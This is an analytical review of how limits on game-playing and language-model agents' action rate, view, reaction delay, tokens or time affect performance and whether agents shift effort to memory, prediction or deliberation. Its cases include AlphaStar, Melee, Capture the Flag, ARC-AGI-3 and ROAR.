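Liu also estimates that, excluding camera moves, AlphaStar gave 58% more effective orders per minute (EPM) than its opponents, which is probably too high. Liu multiplies each side's EPM by the share of its commands that were not camera moves. But DeepMind states that the game's counter already excludes camera moves, and if so, the calculation removes them twice. Without the multiplication, AlphaStar's advantage is 18%.

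Training under a cap doesn't seem to explain the 91%, because the limit covered only *non-duplicate* actions. Repeating an order apparently used none of the agent's allowance, so the cap gave it no reason to stop. The cap did discourage other useless commands, such as flicking between groups of units.

The exemption also removed much of the difficulty that Pietikäinen had described, because repeated clicks could no longer use up the allowance. AlphaStar's success under the tighter limit therefore doesn't refute him. Vinyals and colleagues also tested a frozen agent that had only imitated people, having it play against itself under various limits. The October limit did not affect its performance. This result shows that the limit was loose enough for human-like play, but it doesn't refute Pietikäinen either.

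Liu's reading of the replays gives little support to Irpan's prediction. The Protoss agent opened nearly every game the same way, harassing the enemy's workers first with one type of unit and then another. In one game its army walked back and forth for minutes in front of Lurkers, which attack while invisible, although AlphaStar could have built a unit to detect them. Liu concludes that the agent did no planning and won largely through accurate control.

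Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised DeepMind, had the opposite impression, and in the October post he calls AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely its own". Neither he nor Liu measured whether the agent's strategies had become richer since January. DeepMind also used human games throughout training, which may have narrowed the strategies whatever the action limit was.

Liu proposed tightening the limit further, to 15 or fewer effective actions every five seconds, hoping that agents would then find cleverer tactics. DeepMind had already trained agents under much lower limits.

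### From no limit to no actions

Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents under seven action-rate limits and gave each an Elo rating, which estimates playing strength from game results. They used a simplified setup with one map (Kairos Junction), one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and $10^{10}$ steps of training. AlphaStar's full training also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others, but these runs used only "main agents". The main agents played half their games against their current selves and half against past versions, favouring the past versions they found hardest to beat.

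Each rating is based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. A bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "elite" bot is rated 603.

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per minute | Elo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 1,392 | |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 | +19 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 | +129 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 | −4 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 | −117 |
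| 10% | 26 | 1,145 | −274 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −1,145 |

The paper converts ratings into chances of winning with the formula

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)/400}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ratings. An agent at the standard limit should beat one with no limit in about 59% of games, and one at 10% of the limit in about 73%. Even the agent with 26 actions a minute was far stronger than the elite bot.

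AlphaStar's Elo loss per action removed rises steeply as the limit tightens. Between 264 and 132 actions per minute, each action removed lowered its rating by 0.03 points on average. The average loss per action was 1.8 points in the cut to 66, 6.9 in the cut to 26, and 43 in the last cut. These losses are average shadow prices for retrained agents, and they rise much faster than in the simple two-channel model.

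Halving the standard limit changed the rating by only 4 points, a gap that chance alone could easily produce with 11,000 games per rating. Half of the agent's actions may have hardly mattered. Or the lost actions may have mattered, and the retrained agent made up for them by choosing its remaining actions better or by planning further ahead. Only the second explanation involves compensation, and that compensation would be a shift into another channel only if it came from better planning.

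Testing the agent trained at 100% under the 50% limit, without retraining it, would have helped to separate these possibilities. A drop of 4 points would have suggested that the missing actions were worth little, while a drop of 200 would have suggested that retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. But in the paper's tests of action limits, the only agent that wasn't retrained had only learned to imitate people, and it had never learned to exploit a higher limit.

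### Why did the faster agents play worse?

The agents with 200% of the standard limit and with no limit were 129 and 148 points weaker than the standard agent. A looser limit would not weaken a perfectly trained agent, because it could ignore the extra actions. Something must therefore have gone wrong in the weaker agents' training, unless the standard agent had a lucky run.

Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on "refining micro-tactics than on learning diverse strategies". If they are right, this is substitution through training. Under a loose limit, a small improvement in fast unit control wins more games, so training reinforces it. A tight limit reduces that benefit, so training is more likely to improve strategy instead. The sweep is consistent with this explanation, and is the closest the AlphaStar work comes to supporting the claim that a cap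 on one channel pushes an agent into others.

The tighter limits don't clearly support the explanation. If fast unit control had been crowding out strategy, halving the standard limit should have freed still more training for strategy. The rating didn't rise. A gain in strategy might have cancelled out the loss of actions, but the rating would look the same if there had been no change in either.

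Other explanations fit the drop about equally well:

- The faster agents may have played fewer games. If the $10^{10}$ training steps were steps taken by the agent, as seems likely, then an agent that acted more often used more of them in each game and had less experience of whole games by the end.
- They may have prepared for the wrong opponents. In training, they met copies of themselves, which were also fast. The test opponents included agents that followed 17 chosen strategies and the first 40 main agents and exploiters from AlphaStar's full Protoss training. These had presumably learned under the standard limit, which would favour an agent that had practised against opponents of the same speed.
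- The difference may come from chance in training. The paper gives a single rating for each limit, and even 11,000 games can't show how much ratings vary between training runs. The two loose-limit agents did both come out lower, which makes this less likely.

Vinyals and colleagues report the sweep only for the short, simplified training, so more training would help to test their explanation. If the faster agents were only slower to learn strategy, they should catch up eventually, and adding the exploiters might speed this up by punishing a narrow style of play.

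The researchers could also have measured strategy directly with tools they already had. During the full training, they tracked which units the agents built and how many of the 17 chosen strategies the main agents could beat. If tighter limits push learning towards strategy, the agent at 100% should have built a wider variety of units than the one at 200% and beaten more of the strategies. The paper reports neither measure for the agents in the sweep. It also doesn't report how long those agents kept using what they had seen of an opponent's base, or how far ahead they prepared an attack, so the limits' effect on memory and planning is unknown.

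## What takes over when an agent's view or reaction speed is limited?

The most likely substitutes are remembering more when an agent's view is limited and predicting what is about to happen when its reactions are slow. Experiments with delayed agents show that prediction can make them considerably stronger. In the clearest of these experiments, though, the researchers built the predictor themselves after ordinary training had failed to make up for the delay.

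### What AlphaStar's camera hid

Vinyals and colleagues gave the October 2019 version of AlphaStar a camera so that, like a person, it would have to choose which area to see fully and act in. The agent could not see some attributes of enemy units outside the camera's view, and it could place buildings only within that view.

The limited view restricted AlphaStar much less than a screen restricts a person. AlphaStar still received a list of all the units its side could see, wherever they were. It could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, while a person can select off-screen units only in groups saved under keys beforehand. It could also aim some orders at places outside the view. It picked every target, on screen or off, from the same grid of 256 × 256 points. This made it more accurate than people when aiming outside the view, but less accurate than a person with a mouse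 when aiming within it.

The published paper shows that AlphaStar was unable to take some actions outside its camera view but could take others. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, described a stricter limit in an interview with the games site Rock Paper Shotgun (*I spoke to Google about their AI*), saying that AlphaStar couldn't act outside its camera view.

According to the paper, the agent didn't seem to exploit these freedoms, because its training kept it close to human play. Training penalised AlphaStar whenever its choices differed from those of an agent that imitated people. If the paper is right, this penalty limited substitution in every channel, including those DeepMind hadn't thought to cap. The evidence for this is thin, since the paper cites only a statement by TLO. He also reported that AlphaStar no longer always caught everything when he did several things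 at once, which suggests that the camera mattered.

DeepMind measured the camera's effect on agents that had only imitated people. Such an agent beat the game's built-in elite bot in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one, a drop of 9 percentage points. In a separate test, extra training on 16,000 winning games by strong players raised an imitating agent's win rate by the same amount.

This comparison can't reveal substitution, because imitation trains an agent to match human players' actions rather than to win. Remembering where it last saw the enemy army might help an agent with a camera win more often, but imitation strengthens that memory only if it helps predict a human player's next click. The 9-point gap therefore measures how much the camera hurts an agent that hasn't been trained to find ways around it.

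In January 2019, DeepMind had also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one with a camera and one without. That camera was stricter than October's because the agent saw only what was on screen and could aim only at the visible region. Both agents first learned from human games and then trained for seven days against the other AlphaStar agents. The camera agent quickly caught up and ended almost level, both agents scoring above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal estimate of Blizzard's rating for human players.

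Reinforcement learning thus nearly closed the gap between the two interfaces. The camera agent may have made up for its narrower view with better memory, but the scores would look the same if the camera had hardly restricted it. The second explanation is quite plausible, because DeepMind found that agents without a camera already "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. If those agents were already dealing with one place at a time, a camera would have restricted them little.

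A prototype with the camera then lost an exhibition game to MaNa, whom the earlier agents had beaten. MaNa repeatedly threatened the agent's base with a transport carrying a few units. The agent brought its army back each time and never built the flying unit that could have chased the transport away.

The camera was one of several changes that could explain the loss, and one game can't separate their effects. The prototype had trained for only seven days, while the earlier agents came out of a 14-day programme. MaNa had also learned something about how AlphaStar plays, and copied its habit of building extra workers. Silver said afterwards that it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents.

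### Memory in place of sight

AlphaStar's memory is a *recurrent network*, which carries numbers from one step to the next and updates them each time the agent acts. In January 2019 it had three layers of 384 units each. Vinyals explained at the time that this memory keeps track of every action the agent has taken and every place its camera has visited, so the agent can track what it has built without going back to look. Using a camera also makes the memory span more actions, because a game that took about 1,000 actions without camera moves could take two or three times as many with them.

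Vinyals was describing what the memory makes possible, but neither of DeepMind's reports on AlphaStar compares what the agents with and without a camera held in memory, so we don't know whether the camera agent remembered more.

DeepMind had already used suitable methods in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, where Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams try to steal each other's flags, and players "tag" opponents to send them back to their own base. Each agent sees only what is in front of it, as an 84 × 84 pixel image.

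To test what information an agent's internal state contained, the researchers recorded that state during play and trained a simple classifier to answer yes-or-no questions from it. When asked whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the classifier scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The researchers also logged which stored memories the agent retrieved. Once it had found the entrances to both bases on an unfamiliar map, it mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances.

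Here the agents use memory for something they could otherwise do by seeing the whole map, which is consistent with substitution. To test for substitution, the researchers would have had to train similar agents that could see the whole map and check whether those agents remembered less about the entrances.

How well memory can make up for a limited view depends on how predictable the hidden part of the world is. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues studied systems whose state an agent can't see and has to infer from a series of observations. If each state always leads to the same next state, a very simple recurrent memory can hold everything the agent needs to choose its best action. If the next state is only nearly certain, a similar memory can still identify the current state with an error close to zero.

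A StarCraft base stays where it is, so an agent can rely on one look at it for a long time. An army can turn round as soon as it leaves the agent's view, so even a perfect record of its last position soon becomes useless. Limiting the agent to a camera view should therefore make memory of fixed things like bases much more valuable, with little change in the value of remembering army positions.

Benchmarks don't settle how common the first case is. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) collects tasks in which memory improves performance. The collection is a sensible way to compare different kinds of memory, but its tasks were chosen because memory helps in them, so it can't show how often hiding something makes memory more valuable.

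### What a delay does

A delayed agent has to choose an action without seeing the current state of the game, which has changed since its latest observation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) therefore treats a late observation as a special case of a hidden one.

AlphaStar's reaction time had two parts. The network connection and computation added about 110 milliseconds (ms) between a frame of the game and the resulting action. Each time the agent acted, it also chose how long to wait before looking again, which was 370 ms on average and sometimes several seconds. If all the waits had been equal, an unexpected event would have fallen halfway through one on average, and the agent would have responded after about 185 + 110 = 295 ms. Uneven waits make the average response time longer, because an event is more likely to fall within a long wait than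 a short one.

We can't learn much about substitution from either part. The 110 ms delay applied only when AlphaStar played in real time, not during training, so AlphaStar was a frozen agent with respect to it. AlphaStar chose the waits itself, so they weren't a cap.

The 2001 fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee allows a much better test. It runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent with no delay can respond within 17 ms, while an average person takes about 250 ms, or 15 frames. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) took 12 frames as the fastest plausible human reaction and trained agents to play at about that speed.

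They put a queue between the agent and the game. Each new action joins the back of the queue while the game carries out the action at the front, so every action takes effect $d$ steps after the agent chose it. This delays what the agent does, not what it sees, but the difference doesn't matter. As *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains, delays in sensing, computing and acting affect decisions only through their total. (A rule that limits only the total would therefore let an agent with fast sensors spend the time it saves on computing.)

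The agent also receives the contents of the queue, so in principle it has all the information it needs. The same is true when observations arrive late. According to *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), if the agent knows the last state it saw and the $d$ actions it has taken since, a standard learning algorithm can treat the problem as an ordinary one without losing the best policy.

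The number of possible situations makes learning difficult. With 10 possible actions and a delay of six steps, each state of the game can come with any of a million different queues.

Agents trained under a delay from the start didn't overcome this difficulty, although they would have gained a great deal from predicting well. Firoiu and colleagues trained separate Melee agents for a day each against the game's hardest built-in opponent, with delays of up to five steps of 50 ms. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and ended up playing worse. The results in six Atari games were much the same, although the scores in Ms. Pacman were slightly mixed.

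### Predicting the present

Firoiu and colleagues then added a predictor, a neural network $P$ that takes a state and an action and estimates the next state. The agent starts from the current state $s_t$ and applies $P$ to each action in the queue, oldest first:

$$s_{t,0} = s_t, \qquad s_{t,i+1} = P(s_{t,i},\, a_{t-d+i}).$$

After $d$ rounds, the agent has an estimate, $s_{t,d}$, of the state in which its next action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that state. If its character is standing still but a jump is waiting in the queue, the agent picks a move for a character in mid-air. The training program compared each estimate with the state that actually followed and corrected the predictor.

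The researchers trained three agents, with and without prediction, against one another, all with a delay of about 217 ms, or four steps. The agent that predicted all four steps beat the others by a wide margin. Predicting only two steps wasn't enough. Against the built-in opponent, however, the predictive agents did slightly worse. The researchers think this is because that opponent is easy to exploit and the predictor slows training.

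Finally, they arranged games against "Professor Pro", the top player in the United Kingdom, who ranked 41st in the world:

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (about 208 ms) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (about 242 ms) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

At the same delay, the predictive agent did better after less than half the training, so extra training can't explain its wins, though luck might. If the five wins had been spread at random over the 21 games, all five would have gone to predictive agents about 15% of the time. The contest between the agents is stronger evidence that prediction helps.

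Speed and short-range prediction are substitutes in this game. When the agent has no delay, the predictor has no lag to make up for, but at a delay of four steps it determines who wins. The researchers added the predictor themselves, fixed how far ahead it looked and fed its output to the policy, so the agent didn't switch from speed to prediction through training. Their experiment shows that prediction is a useful substitute for speed, but not that an optimising agent would develop a predictor unaided.

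Each extra step of delay requires another run of the predictor before every action. At nine steps (about 308 ms), the agent could no longer keep up with the game on the researchers' hardware.

Newer work also suggests that the training method matters as much as the incentive. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) addresses the failure of standard algorithms to compensate for late observations. Many of these algorithms train two networks, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how well the agent is doing. Only the actor has to work in the real game, so during training the critic can use information that arrives too late for the actor. Firoiu and colleagues had already used the same technique.

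Critics with hindsight improved learning under delay on DelayBench, a suite of control tasks, even though the actor's inputs were unchanged. Two agents with the same cap, reward and view of the game can therefore compensate to different degrees. Even a designer who knows that two channels are substitutes can't predict how far an agent will shift between them without knowing how it learns.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) compared three ways of coping with delay in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks:

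- The "memoryless" agent treated the latest observation to arrive as if it were current. It did well under short delays, but quickly got worse as they grew and failed on more complex tasks.
- The "wait" agent stood still until fresh information arrived, which gives up action rate in exchange for sight. It worked only in the simplest task and only under short delays.
- DA-Dreamer, which learns a model of how its surroundings change and takes the delay into account, kept a high success rate even when the delay was long compared with the task.

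The advantage of a learned model over having no memory grew with the delay, which is good evidence that slower reactions make memory and prediction more valuable. But as in Melee, the designers decided which agent got the model, so the comparison doesn't show an agent shifting towards prediction during training.

### An opponent that never rests

A delay can also leave in place an advantage that nobody thought to limit. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built agents for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game. They delayed the agents' decisions by 230 ms on average, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. The agents came in three styles and between them played five professionals.

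The aggressive agent won 11 games and lost 1, while the balanced agent won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive one won 5 and lost 5. In an interview after the first games, the researchers learned that human players often need a short break between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never allowed. So part of its success came from stamina, a channel that the 230 ms delay did not limit.

The delay probably didn't cause this, though this is consistent with an agent drawing its advantage from whatever remains uncapped. Oh and colleagues had deliberately made this agent aggressive by penalising it for long fights and for keeping its distance. They report no games without the delay, and they describe it as a condition of fair matches, not as part of training. The agents also had a recurrent memory, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the delay made them rely on it more.

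### Slowing down a finished agent

The Capture the Flag agents were faster and more accurate than people. On average, they tried to tag an opponent 258 ms after it came into view, while humans took 559 ms. Their tags hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans. People did better at long range, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture. To find out how much of the agents' success came from these advantages, Jaderberg and colleagues randomly discarded some of the tags made by trained agents, without retraining the agents. This lowered their accuracy and lengthened the average time until a tag succeeded.

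At 40% accuracy, the agents still won 90% of their games against a team of mid-level scripted bots, down from 100% at their normal accuracy. Slowing their responses to an average of up to 375 ms had no effect on their wins, but at 448 ms they won 85%.

The agents were frozen, so they can't have learned to fall back on memory or tactics when they lost speed. They had more speed than they needed against these bots, so losing some of it made almost no difference to their results. Even if they had been retrained within that range, they would have had no reason to strengthen another channel. An experimenter looking for substitution would have to start at the point where the handicap makes the agents win fewer games.

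Win rate is also an insensitive measure for a team that nearly always wins. With their accuracy reduced to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was only about the same as the humans'. The handicap had weakened the agents in a way that their win rate mostly didn't show.

Even the slowest agents in the test were much faster than people, who needed 627 ms on average for a successful tag. Discarding tags also left the agents' sight and movement as quick as before, whereas a real delay would have slowed their dodging and steering. Jaderberg and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the agents could achieve, since the agents had never trained under such conditions. Retraining might have recovered some of the lost games, and only then could anyone have looked for a shift between channels.

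### Would a long delay be enough by itself?

One commenter in an online discussion of AlphaStar proposed replacing all its limits with a signal delay of 400 to 500 ms. The commenter argued that fast, accurate clicking would then help little, because the agent would be acting on an outdated view of the battle. Uncertainty about the present would instead push it to think seconds or even minutes ahead. The proposal is appealing in practice because the designer would have only one number to set.

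The Melee experiments support part of this. Delay made the agents play much worse and made prediction valuable. But an agent with a delay of 450 ms needs to predict only 450 ms ahead. The Melee predictor looked no further than the end of its queue, and Firoiu and colleagues list planning beyond that point as future work. Half a second makes almost no difference to a decision about when to build a new base, so a delay should barely change the value of such plans. Planning would account for more of the agent's success only because the agent fought worse, which isn't substitution.

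A delay doesn't rule out fast, accurate control either. Suppose an enemy unit is walking in a straight line at 4 metres per second. With a delay of 450 ms, the agent sees it 1.8 metres behind its true position. An agent that remembers two earlier sightings can work out the unit's speed and direction, then aim 1.8 metres ahead of where it appears to be. The agent will miss only if the unit turns or stops in the meantime. It can predict its own units even more easily, because it knows what orders it has given them.

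The agent can also send a burst of actions without waiting to see what each one does. Despite their reaction delay, the Melee agents that played Professor Pro could take up to 1,800 actions a minute, because they made a decision every second frame. The researchers estimated that top professionals in games such as StarCraft rarely exceed 400.

AlphaStar's first matches give a rough idea of how the proposed 450 ms delay would affect play. The agents that beat MaNa took 350 ms on average to respond, and one of them still overwhelmed him by controlling three groups of Stalkers at once. Some of their responses were much quicker than average, so a fixed 450 ms delay would have hurt them more. Still, slow reactions on average didn't make these agents rely on strategy instead of fast fighting.

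TLO credited a different limit, the one on action rate, with doing that. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier AlphaStar often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more diverse soon after DeepMind imposed the limit. Vinyals likewise said that the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible. These are the impressions of two people who worked on the project, so they are weak evidence about the action limit and no evidence that a delay would have been enough.

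An experimenter could test the proposal by training agents at several delays with no limit on their actions, then measuring how fast and accurately they act in fights and how long before an attack they start preparing for it. If the commenter is right, agents with longer delays should start preparing earlier. If the agents only learn to aim half a second ahead, the designer will still need to limit how often they act.

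## Do language-model agents shift effort when their actions, tokens or time are limited?

Language-model agents can often take fewer actions by thinking for longer. But the experiments so far limited models only after training, so they provide evidence about how the channels are linked but don't test whether training under a limit shifts effort between them.

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model again and again. On each call, the model reads its *context*, a text that holds its instructions and a record of what has happened. It then usually writes some reasoning and chooses what to do next. Such an agent has at least five channels:

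- actions, which change the environment, such as a move in a game
- tool calls, which ask another program for something, such as a web search
- reasoning tokens, the word fragments that the model writes before it acts
- elapsed time
- the length of the context, which serves as the agent's working memory

It is hard to limit an agent's actions, tokens or time without affecting the other two. Tokens take time to write, and the output of each tool call adds tokens to the context that the model has to read.

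### ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that efficiency could be measured in data, time, computation or risk, but it uses the number of actions to represent them all, which it calls an "opinionated decision". It argues that an agent that takes fewer actions also needs less data and runs fewer risks. That argument doesn't extend to computation, because an agent can do any amount of computation between actions.

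Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI system that finishes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If people need 10 actions to complete a level, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the overall game score. The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

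There is no penalty for thinking between actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count tool calls, reasoning steps or retries, and the game does not change until the system acts. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists this "zero-cost internal computation" among the benchmark's basic properties. In the example above, going from 20 actions to 19 raises the score from 25% to 27.7%, even if saving that action takes a million tokens of reasoning.

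ARC Prize does set some limits on thinking outside the score. Its testing policy sets a token limit for each model and caps the cost of an official run at $10,000. Neither limit seems to constrain the best systems much, because every published run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost more than $17,000. The foundation also publishes costs alongside scores, although costs don't affect the scores.

### Does the score reward long deliberation?

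When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the most detailed figures on spending. It tested six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and tested each setting in two ways. In the standard test, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, condensed when the conversation gets long.

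| Reasoning effort | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning kept | Cost, notes only (rounded) | Cost, reasoning kept (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

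The best run cost about $342 for each of the set's 55 games. A human tester received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for finishing it.

With notes only, more effort mostly raised the score. But the runs with the most effort were also the cheapest in both tests, probably because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer calls, and each call adds the cost of reading the context again. A model that never understands the game keeps making calls until it reaches the cap on actions. So although the score doesn't penalise thinking, Astra's high scores didn't come from the largest total spending.

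The table also suggests that memory and deliberation may be substitutes. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points when the model had only its notes, but less than one point when it kept its reasoning. Most of that contrast could be a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 98% has little room to improve. Cost has no such ceiling, and the extra effort saved about $12,000 with notes only and $4,000 with reasoning kept. ARC Prize also compared 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both tests, and found that keeping the reasoning cut total tokens by 49%. Presumably a model that can't remember its conclusions has to work them out again. But the totals include tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, so we can't tell how much of the difference was extra thinking. Each score also comes from a single run, and the model oddly scored higher with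 no effort than with low effort, so small gaps may not be reliable.

Keeping the reasoning helped an earlier model too. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model kept and condensed its reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, while the official result for the GPT-5.6 models was 7.78%. Systems with the same limit on actions can therefore get very different scores because they differ in memory, which the score doesn't count.

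### Simulating the game instead of playing it

An agent that can write programs can also save actions by building a copy of the game from what it has seen so far and trying out moves there. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents on the 25 public games. The simplest only had to describe the game's rules in words, though it could still run code. The most elaborate had to write a working simulator, simplify it from time to time, and check that it reproduced every recorded observation exactly. None of this work used actions in the real game.

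The most elaborate agent scored highest with both of the main study's models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at both effort settings. Its lead was sometimes narrow, and it used substantially more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it finished every level in fewer than half the actions people needed. At maximum effort, the agent that wrote its rules in words also finished every level, using 41% fewer actions than people. A capable model can apparently achieve most of the reduction in actions without maintaining a simulator.

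Rodionov's results are good evidence that computation can replace actions, but they are not evidence that the limit on actions caused the agents to compute more, because every agent played under the same scoring and no model was trained on that scoring.

There are two reasons to doubt that the scoring explains why Astra used so few actions. First, the benchmark's published standard prompt gives the model the goal of winning but doesn't mention that its actions are counted. Second, at maximum effort with its reasoning kept, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, although the formula gives no further credit beyond about 13% fewer. Astra may simply be good at working out a game's rules, which would save actions even if they weren't scored.

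A developer could still train a model on similar games with this score as the reward. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Such training would penalise actions but not thinking, so if the two are substitutes, the model should learn to think more before each move. To test this, an experimenter would have to train a second copy on the same games without penalising actions, then compare how many tokens the two copies write per action.

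*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes an experiment much like this. At each step, an agent in a small grid world would choose whether to observe, act or deliberate, with a charge for every token. The experimenter would then crop or delay the agent's observations, restrict its actions or change the charges, and see whether it shifts among the three choices. The plan starts with a frozen language model and a controller that learns how to divide the agent's effort. This would test whether the controller shifts effort, which is probably much easier than retraining the whole model.

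### When the game doesn't wait

An agent isn't penalised for being slow in ARC-AGI-3, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, built a shooting game that keeps running while the model thinks. Up to four agents collect coins or fight one another for five minutes, and each receives a score between 0 and 1. The game advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds (ms), and if an agent hasn't chosen a new action in time, its character does nothing for that step. For comparison, the researchers ran a turn-based version that waits for every agent.

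To isolate the effect of slowness, they ran the model Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware, with 250 ms steps, and added a delay to each of its responses:

| Added delay | Average score | Steps with a new action | Shots that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 74% | 27% |
| 250 ms | 0.29 | 49% | 25% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.18 | 20% | 14% |
| 3,000 ms | 0.12 | 8% | 7% |

The delayed Melee agents could keep acting at their normal rate, but a model in ROAR starts its next decision only after finishing the last one, so the delay both slowed its responses and reduced the number of actions it could take. The fall in score can't be attributed to either change alone.

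Qwen's accuracy fell along with its action rate, so it didn't make up for lost actions by aiming better. One would expect this from a frozen model whose information is out of date. Qwen also had few ways to compensate. The researchers had turned off its reasoning mode, and it chose each action from the current observation alone, so it couldn't work out where a moving target was heading. The result isn't evidence against substitution in a trained agent, which might learn to lead its shots or stay behind cover.

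Another of their experiments varied what an agent perceives. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the cooperative and single-player levels with different kinds of input:

| Input | Median response time | Score when the game waits | Score with 250 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.5 s | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Text and image | 3.0 s | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Text, image, depth and sound | 3.8 s | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Adding the image raised the score by 0.59 points in the turn-based game, which waited for the agent to act, but by only 0.06 in real time. Adding depth and sound as well helped a little in the turn-based game and not at all in real time. Perception helped less when the agent had less time, so time and perception were complements here. If that holds for trained agents, an agent that learned to play under time pressure would rely less on rich perception rather than substituting it for time.

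Part of this link arises because the image doubled the response time, which made every action later and rarer. The researchers could have separated the effect of the image from the effect of the delay by slowing the text-only agent to three seconds as well. If its score had then dropped far below 0.12, the image would be more useful in real time than it appears from the figure of 0.06.

Deliberation followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and let it reason in several steps, which raised its median response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. These changes helped considerably in the turn-based cooperative game, hardly helped when game steps lasted 250 ms, and hurt performance when they lasted 40 ms. With the same additions, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B still responded in under 0.2 seconds, and its score with 250 ms steps rose from 0.00 to 0.05. Longer thinking seems to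 help in real time only if the model can still respond quickly enough.

The researchers further trained one model in the study, the small Gemma-4 E4B, using reinforcement learning for 30,000 steps of the single-player level. Its turn-based score rose from 0.06 to 0.17. It also improved from zero to 0.14 with 250 ms steps and to 0.08 with 40 ms steps. These real-time gains came from skills it had learned without time pressure, because all of the training took place in the turn-based game. The model is therefore still a frozen agent with respect to the time limit.

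A version trained in real time would properly test this, provided that the time limit binds. Gemma usually responds in about 65 ms, so even before the training it had a new action ready for 99% of the 250 ms steps. With 40 ms steps it had one ready for only 51%, so an agent retrained at that speed would have an incentive to play differently.

### Limiting the reasoning or the tool calls

More thinking seems to substitute for actions in ARC-AGI-3's games but to increase them in software repair. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of Kimi-K3 and counted its turns, each of which can include tool calls. The number of turns hardly changed in customer-service tasks, but more reasoning came with more turns in software repair. One possible explanation is that a model that thinks harder about a bug also finds more things to check, and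 nothing in that benchmark penalises checking. Both the ARC-AGI-3 and software-repair results come from models that had already been trained.

A limit on tokens, like a limit on actions per minute, can also fail to bind because the agent can cut padding, such as a StarCraft player's empty clicks or a language model's repeated plans. Zeng and colleagues had another model mark reasoning that looked useless and deleted it while Kimi-K3 was working. Deleting 41% to 46% of the reasoning left Kimi-K3's success rate largely unchanged. An agent trained under a token limit would probably cut this padding long before it needed to take more actions instead. However, Kimi-K3 had already written the text before it was deleted, and writing it may have helped the model choose its next step. A limit that prevented it from writing the text could therefore do more harm.

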